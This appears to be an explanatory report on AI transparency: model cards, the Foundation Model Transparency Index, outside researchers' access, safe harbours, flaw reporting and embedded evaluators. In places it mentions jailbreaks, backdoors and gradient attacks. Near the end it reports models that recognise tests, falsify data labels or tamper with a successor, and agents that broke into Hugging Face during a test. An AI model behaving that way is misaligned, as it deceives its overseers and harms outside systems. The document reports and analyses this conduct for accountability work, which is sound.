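- "We tested the model on 10,000 people who took out loans in 2023 and repaid them. It would have refused 800 of them (8%). The rate was 7% for white borrowers (630 of 9,000) and 17% for Black borrowers (170 of 1,000). It was highest for Black borrowers under 30, at 25% (100 of 400). We have no results for people whom lenders refused."

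Both entries are true and include the 8% figure, which is close to the rate for white borrowers because they make up nine-tenths of the test. A lender with equal numbers of white and Black customers could work out from the second entry, but not the first, that it should expect to refuse about 12% of good borrowers. Only the second entry would give it a reason to have staff review refusals of younger applicants.

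### What developers fill in

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Around three-quarters of the cards had something in the training section, compared with 17% for limitations, 15% for evaluation and 2% for environmental impact. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none. Downloads of those models then rose moderately, so developers may benefit from writing better cards.

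A completed section can still be as unhelpful as the first entry above. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) therefore compared what cards contain with what experts say they should contain. They drew up a list of 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies and ten actual cards. The requirements include naming who is liable for harm, describing how the developer looked for bias, and explaining how a person can override the model.

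Earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, but together those five covered only 13 of the 43 requirements. The other five, for models then trending on Hugging Face, covered 11. All ten cards had information on the quality of the data, training or test results. They had almost nothing on fairness, and nothing on how people could get an explanation of the model's predictions.

Ten cards are a small sample, and some requirements do not suit a developer who only uploads a model for others to use. Such a developer cannot describe how people will learn they are talking to an AI, because the deployer decides that. But the format also accounts for some of the omissions. The 2019 framework covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, so a developer could complete every section and still leave more than half the requirements unanswered. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see cards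 mainly as a way to advertise what their models can do.

Inconsistent layout makes model cards hard to compare. In a sample of 100 cards from Hugging Face, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names. Information on how to use the model appeared under 97 different names. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 20% had anything on interpretability.

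### Scoring documents automatically

Reading documentation by hand takes a long time, so Mamirov and colleagues built a system in which language models do it:

1. The software takes one model and one topic, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).
2. It searches the web for relevant passages in model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories.
3. Three language models independently label what it finds as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label wins.
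4. The software turns the labels into points and adds them up. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points out of 100 and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, another 20. Hardware, software and energy use together are worth 5.

Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Some leading companies scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Developers lost the most points on tests for deception, missing 148 of the 200 available (4 per model).

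The method is cheap enough for a regulator or a campaign group to repeat every month, but its accuracy is uncertain. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that all three models make. One of their highest scores, about 80%, went to xAI. In the same month, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 out of 100. Part of this gap arises because the index has many more questions about data and computing power, and because it covers Grok 3, whereas xAI had since published a card for Grok 4.1. Still, a buyer could not judge from either number alone whether xAI documents its models well.

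Wan and colleagues tested automation by having an AI agent and human researchers search for the same information about six companies. On average, the agent found more than the humans on 13 of the 100 questions per company, and the humans found more on 8. But the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, and experts had to check all of it. This suggests that software like the Atlas system is better at finding documents than at judging them.

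### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced the 2025 edition. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build products on, and the index scores each company on its flagship one. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point:

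- 34 "upstream" indicators concern what went into the model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data, the pay of data workers, the energy used and the total cost.
- 30 "model" indicators concern the model itself, such as its architecture, its risks and whether outsiders can repeat the developer's tests.
- 36 "downstream" indicators concern its use, such as which governments have contracts for it and whether the developer might sue researchers who test it in good faith.

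Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. The team made many indicators stricter for the 2025 edition. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Companies can also earn some points without supplying the information. If a company lacks a figure because, say, a cloud provider ran the computers, it gets the point for saying so and naming the provider. It generally gets the point if it says clearly that a contract forbids disclosure. These rules are fair to the companies, but they make the scores harder to interpret. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, reported that they lack key information on how customers use their models, yet IBM earned 80% of the points for usage data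 and Writer earned 100%.

The index has changed its source of information with each edition. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports, and 14 of the 19 it approached (74%) did so. In 2025 only 7 of 23 (30%) agreed, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team then wrote reports for six others it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and received no score. A company that expects to score badly may therefore gain by refusing to take part.

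Two team members score each answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then receives its draft scores with the reasons for them and has a week to respond. It can correct mistakes, clarify an answer or disclose something new, and emails and meetings often follow. In 2025 this stage raised scores by almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

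### Results from 2023 to 2025

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Lowest score | 12 | 33 | 14 |
| Who wrote the reports | Index team | Developers | Developers (7), index team (6) |

(The exact average for 2025 is 40.69, which the team's publications give as either 40 or 41.)

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give them access to the data. It also disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went to processing data and only $2 million to the final pre-training run. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Stanford HAI notes that they shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks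 or how they reduce those risks.

A company's score seems to depend partly on who its customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. Publishing a model's weights is a less reliable sign that a company is open in other respects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published the weights of their flagship models but averaged only 30.

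Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data (15% of the points on average), the computing power used to build their models (26%), how people use the models (25%) and how that use affects society (29%). Ten of the 13 companies gave none of the key information about environmental impact. The companies whose models had probably used the most computing power were also the most secretive about it.

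Some information about use now appears in other documents. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Such reports are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar threats. Allison-Hope and Wallace both have ties to the non-profit Partnership on AI. They start from the reader, as Mei and colleagues do, and also ask what decisions a disclosure could inform. The threat reports do well by that standard, but they cover selected cases and so cannot show how common misuse is.

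As of early December 2026, the latest edition of the index seems to be the 2025 one, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its scores concern models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which those companies have since replaced several times. But Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a set of digital trading cards for comparing what AI labs disclose, includes models from 2026.

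### How far the fall is real

The fall from 58 to 41 compares different companies answering different questions. The published scores make it possible to remove some of these differences:

| Developers compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

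Most of the fall comes from changes in which companies the index covers. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5.

Who wrote the report also matters, because a company can reveal things that the index team could not find. In 2025, reports written by the team scored about half as high as those written by companies. The last row of the table removes this difference by leaving out Anthropic and Mistral, but that may exclude too much. Mistral lost 37 points, and it may have declined to write a report because it wanted to disclose less. The average change is also small even though individual scores changed a lot. Five of the seven companies scored lower, including Meta (down 29) and OpenAI (down 14), while IBM rose by 31 and Writer by 16.

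The indicators changed even more than the companies. The team kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many of the adapted indicators are stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as before could easily have lost points.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and list changes in the indicators, companies, reporting methods and actual disclosures as possible causes of the fall. They do not estimate how much each contributed. For firmer evidence, they compared what the same companies disclosed on the same points in both years and found that some information had disappeared. OpenAI no longer named its compute provider, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Mistral's flagship model no longer had open weights. Meta had stopped describing which behaviours its model should avoid and published no technical report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues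 link these changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market.

Meta, Mistral and OpenAI seem to have become less transparent, but the scores cannot establish that the industry as a whole did, let alone by 17 points.

The rise in 2024 is more likely to be real, because that edition used the same 100 indicators as the first. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the improvement therefore happened because the index team asked companies for information, which may also help explain why it did not last once fewer companies agreed to answer.

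### What a high score means

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a detailed criticism of the first edition of the index in 2023. It objected mainly that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. BLOOM-Z, an openly released research model, lost points because its creators did not report which market sectors used it. They could not have known, since anyone could download the model and run it privately. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 out of 100 even though the company had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. By EleutherAI's count, releasing the weights and training data, which matter most to researchers, was worth only 3 points.

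The critics were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, but several of their examples are persuasive. For instance, the index team had marked BLOOM-Z down for not reporting who owned the computers, when this was in the model's research paper. After correcting what they regarded as errors, the critics gave BLOOM-Z 85%, compared with 53% in the index.

Later editions deal with some of these complaints. The 2025 index scores only companies, and it counts a test as reproducible only if the developer releases the code and prompts. It still gives one point for open weights, the same as for an organisation chart. Scoring every item equally is simple and hard to manipulate, but it means two companies with the same total may differ greatly in how much an outside researcher could learn about their models.

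EleutherAI also predicted that companies would treat the index as a checklist and hire people to write whatever earned points. Wan and colleagues report that nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers, and that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in. This isn't necessarily bad, since IBM's cost breakdown is useful even if IBM published it only to earn a point. Writing for points is a greater danger with indicators that a company can satisfy with general prose, such as a description of its model's benefits.

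Even a perfect score would not show that a model is safe, because a developer earns the same point for reporting alarming results from its risk tests as for reporting reassuring ones. It also would not show that the developer's answers are true, because the team judges whether an answer is specific enough and does not inspect the training data or computers behind it.

### Checking what developers write

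Most of the information in model cards and system cards comes from the developer alone. The developer chooses which tests to run, which version of the model to test, how to divide people into groups and which results to publish. Some laws now require developers to cover certain topics, but a developer can cover a topic without giving readers a way to check what it wrote.

Developers' test results can be difficult to check. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies in the index published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how many of the test questions were also in the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers. Only four companies published risk tests when they released their models, and only IBM's were reproducible. Three companies published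 evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but outsiders could not repeat any of those tests.

Researchers can run new tests on a model if its weights are public. Otherwise, they can test the version the company offers to customers, which may differ from the one described in the model card. Neither approach can confirm how much energy the training used or whether the company paid its data workers what it says it did. Those facts are in the company's records, which few outsiders see.

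A lender that bought the invented credit model could test it on its own past borrowers to see whether the error rate for Black borrowers was close to 17%, but an applicant could not. If the developer had tried several ways of grouping borrowers and published only the one with the smallest gaps between groups, neither the lender nor the applicant could tell from the card.

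## Access for outside researchers

An applicant who is refused credit cannot test the model behind the decision, but a researcher may be able to. What the researcher can find out depends on how much access the developer or deployer gives.

### Levels of access

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves closed |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Does the chatbot tell someone with a persistent headache to see a doctor? | When it refuses to answer, did the model refuse or did a separate filter step in? |
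| Programming interface (API) | How often does a lending decision change when only the college changes? | How close was the model to deciding the other way? |
| Deeper interface, with raw outputs or fine-tuning | Does a little extra training undo the model's safety training? | Which internal process produced the answer? |
| Usage data | How many people ask for medical advice, and what answers do they get? | How would the model handle a request that nobody has made yet? |
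| Open weights | Does the model internally represent an applicant's sex when the form leaves it out? | Which documents did it learn this from? |
| Training data | Did the developer train the model on the questions in a published test? | Did the developer know this when it published the score? |

An API lets a researcher's software send requests directly to a model, so one person can run thousands of tests with the same settings. The public product usually adds its own instructions and filters, so API results may not hold for the chatbot people use. Raw outputs include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the researcher supplies.

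The table runs roughly from least to most access, but a researcher can have one of the later levels without the earlier ones. Someone who downloads a model's weights, for example, learns nothing about how its users behave. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts training data, documentation and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

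Black-box access also varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says it can include a version of the model without its training to refuse, and the option to switch off the filters around the model. Either would help an evaluator tell whether a model cannot do something dangerous or only declines to. The paper also counts time as part of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

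### Whether black-box access is enough

According to Casper and colleagues, outside audits of leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, relied on little more than black-box access, which is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors test only the ones they think of. They may find failures, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can show that there are none. For example, ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

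An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Software can follow them towards an input that makes the model fail, which is much faster than guessing. As evidence, Casper and colleagues point out that researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models and then trying them on these closed models. This shows how powerful gradients are, but also that researchers could break the closed models without their weights.

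Another of their examples is less convincing. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to that claim. This logic is sound, but a capable model will nearly always represent something a user has just told it. The auditor could therefore rarely rule out pandering this way, and finding the information in the activations would not show whether the model used it.

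Since then, researchers have continued to learn a lot from prompts alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes safety tests in which several frontier models earned good ratings under normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. The planted-hint experiments, which showed models leaving out what had influenced them, needed only the models' answers and written reasoning. At a 2024 workshop co-organised by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a commercial model.

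All of these experiments found something wrong. Black-box access is often enough to show that a model has a particular fault, but researchers can rarely use it to rule faults out. White-box access probably could not rule them out in a frontier model today either, since even developers' own researchers cannot yet fully explain how one works. The more dependable benefits of deeper access are probably simpler, such as fine-tuning a model to bring out an ability that its safety training had suppressed, or reading the developer's own test results to see what it did not test.

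*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it shows how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who studied only the weights would miss anything the deployer had added around them. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, because a minimum may not be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny. It also notes that companies have not adopted all the secure auditing arrangements that are already possible.

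### Why the number of tests matters

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. They run n independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A hundred clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, and if one of the tests fails, the researcher needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim. This precision matters for a popular product because, with a million relevant conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 dangerous recommendations daily.

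Whether 30,000 tests are feasible depends on the type of access. With a consumer account limited to, say, 100 messages a day, they would take 300 days. Through an API at one cent per test, they would cost $300, and the main obstacle would be the company's limit on requests per minute. If each test were a long task for an AI agent and cost $5, the total would be $150,000. Testing ten languages separately to the same standard would multiply these figures by ten. Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits on commercial versions can keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

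The formula is also valid only if the tests are independent and resemble the cases of interest. A researcher learns much less from 30,000 rewordings of one question than from 30,000 different questions. Without usage data, the researcher has to guess what people ask. The bound does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker keeps looking until they find an input that works.

Researchers with deeper access can sometimes use fewer queries. If the dangerous answer is a single word, such as "yes", a researcher who can see log-probabilities might learn from one query that the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.0001. A researcher who could only sample answers would see it about once in 10,000 tries. Log-probabilities are less useful in this way for long answers, because a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

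### What deters researchers

Thousands of prompts written to make a model misbehave look much like an attack, and companies' terms of service often treat them as one. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven AI companies. Terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what safety researchers do, including jailbreaking. The companies could close an account without giving a reason, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

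OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly suspended accounts during public-interest research. The one case described in detail involves an artist who found a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, and users suspended this way can soon lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

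Researchers in the United States also have to consider two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, but it is unclear how the law applies to someone who writes prompts that get a model to break its rules. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

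According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond by choosing milder subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images, or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. The risk is greater for people who need the same account for other work. But this evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all decided to do such research anyway. They acknowledge that the sample leaves out anyone who was put off entirely, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, so it is hard to say how much research the rules have prevented.

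### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under computer fraud law, waive its claims under copyright law, and set aside any terms of service that forbid the work. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would include independent review of access requests, an appeals process, and reinstatement of accounts penalised by mistake.

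In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They would also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal. Whether a researcher had followed these rules would be decided afterwards, if necessary in court. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, although Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time allowed it to be.

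Criminals might call themselves researchers. This is a small problem for the legal promise, which protects only people who can show that they followed the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious prompts are still arriving, long before anyone can review the user's conduct. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse by the people they approve. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary of this kind for Meta's social media data. A company that won't share the decision about whom to approve could at least run a transparent appeals process.

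Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal charges. Those who test whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may break the law if it does, and only governments can change that.

More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report also argues that companies cannot match the scale and diversity of outside evaluators, since thousands of people are willing to test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies can publish permission to test and promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation, and can make both conditional on responsible disclosure.

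### Reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. Software security has long had rules about whom to tell and when, but Carlini said at the 2024 workshop that his own process for AI was as ad hoc as writing a paper and posting it online. If other companies have built the flawed model into their products, it is unclear whether the researcher should tell only the developer or every deployer as well.

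*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending software security practices to AI. Researchers would submit standardised reports and follow shared rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect the people who submit them. A shared body or system would then pass each report to everyone whose products might be affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on other companies' models.

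In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found little standardisation. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that these systems existed.

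The researchers then built a form that can send one report to several developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only six fields are compulsory. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 49 experts who commented on it, and the researchers describe all three companies as collaborators. But this involvement does not oblige the companies to fix what people report through the form, or to protect those people from suspension.

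Smaller companies may have no channel for reporting flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) identified 96 AI vendors with no way to report a vulnerability and another seven that explicitly refused reports about AI flaws. One of the seven, the online marketplace Skroutz, declared its AI chatbot out of scope.

### What companies have adopted

Companies have adopted parts of both proposals, but none of the programmes described below fully matches either. OpenAI acted first, extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 safe-harbour paper, although the paper's authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

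In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other businesses, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if someone else sues them, according to HackerOne (2026). This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but lists no AI developer as having adopted the safe harbour.

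Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, have expanded faster. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers attacks such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. That threshold suits a company deciding what to fix first, but it excludes rare failures that take thousands of tests to find. General jailbreaks are also out of scope. OpenAI accepts reports on biological risks through a separate programme that requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

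Longpre and colleagues' survey of reporting systems found that Google's bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company defines. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Meta's bounties for catastrophic risks among the company's improvements. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. It defines good-faith research as testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability. A study of whether a model gives Black and white applicants different financial advice might not fit that definition.

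These programmes reward people for finding what a company wants to know about. A safe harbour would also protect people investigating questions the company would prefer not to have examined, but companies have promised much less protection for that kind of research.

### Applying for access

Some companies give selected researchers free credits or deeper access. OpenAI also has a network of outside testers, who apply to join and are assigned to projects at the company's discretion. CyberScoop reports that some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Programmes like these can give researchers access to models before release, which a safe harbour for public products would not, but the company decides who takes part and often what they study.

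Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that access programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers strongly suspected that knowing someone at the company helped applicants get access. Outsiders cannot check this suspicion without published figures on applications and refusals. A more basic indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is whether a company has disclosed a protocol for granting outsiders API credits.

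Public computing resources can make researchers less dependent on companies. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource gives them computing power and other resources, including credits that AI developers contribute. Such support matters even for models that anyone can download. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so running it would require 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, more than most university departments can spare.

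In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Article 40 is relevant to AI mainly because these services use AI to rank and recommend content. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot itself or a designated service builds it in.

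To obtain data that is not public, researchers apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, or the measures platforms take against such a risk. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can object that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. Unlike in a company's own programme, the regulator decides who qualifies.

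This route opened on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Article 40 also entitles eligible researchers, including some at non-profits, to data that is already public on a platform, but early access was poor. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers follow burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms had prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public posts automatically. Researchers with a legal right to data may therefore still need a regulator that is willing to enforce it.

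### What open weights allow and conceal

Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights can run 30,000 tests without asking permission or using an account that the developer could suspend. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much early safety research used Meta's Llama models. The downloaded copy also stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw the model behind its API. Researchers with the weights can also calculate gradients, record activations and fine-tune the model however they like.

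Licences may still impose conditions. Llama 2's licence ended a user's right to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation, which would discourage an artist from trying to prove that the model had copied their work.

Results from open models do not always apply to the systems most people use. Wan and colleagues record that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the 2025 transparency index were available only through an API. Some attacks carry over from open models to closed ones, but researchers have to test each one to find out. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model can also add filters and instructions that are not in the weights.

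Researchers can also learn little from the weights about how the developer made the model. Even unlimited testing of DeepSeek-R1 may not show whether its training data included a test's answers.

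## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and people. They might find out what the company's own staff noticed during training, which nobody can tell from a downloaded model. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted such evaluators. Two months later OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations, on much narrower terms than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

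### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research tests models for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why final tests are not enough:

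- Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A model might, for example, try to tamper with its own successor.
- Many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. It matters whether the company monitors every place where the model runs, and what staff do when a monitor flags something.
- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret.

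Apollo's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Apollo argues that final tests could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This seems right, although an embedded evaluator would also have missed it unless they happened to be watching that test.

Apollo's own results show the problem of models recognising tests most clearly. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that the organisation had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its written reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment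 either way.

Astra's mentions of the test do not explain the improvement on their own. If Astra had mentioned the test in half of those runs and all the falsified labels came from the other half, the rate in that half would still be only 0.34%. Runs are harder to interpret when a model recognises a test without writing that it has, which Anthropic found by reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6. If nearly all of Astra's other runs were like this, we can learn almost nothing from Apollo's test about how the model behaves when it thinks its actions have real consequences.

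Evaluators inside the company have some ways around this. They can read records of the model's ordinary work for staff, which nobody set up as a test, or examine earlier checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. Companies rarely let outsiders see these records or checkpoints.

### The September pledges

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leaders of frontier AI companies called in September for "pacing the frontier" of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. The companies committed to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic pledged first and Altman responded with a similar pledge on September 12. By then, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people well beyond the field. Elon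 Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support of embedding outside organisations.

A short post on social media does not specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may examine or what they may publish. Apollo warned at the end of September that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions about frontier development.

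*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 22 that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software security researchers commonly accept a similar delay, so this one is reasonable if it has a limit.

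### The Forum's conditions and its AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter on September 18. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want every frontier company to embed evaluators, under at least five conditions:

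1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control over their reports. They disclose conflicts of interest and do what they can to reduce them. No frontier company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or pays them anything that depends on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise. It encourages them to say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
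3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for temporary redactions, but only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by other means. Their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
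5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can use the systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, and can talk candidly with relevant staff one to one.

Some signatories work for organisations, such as Transluce and METR, that hope to embed evaluators in AI companies, so they have an interest in generous access. But several of the conditions would also restrict those organisations, especially the ban on other significant business with frontier companies.

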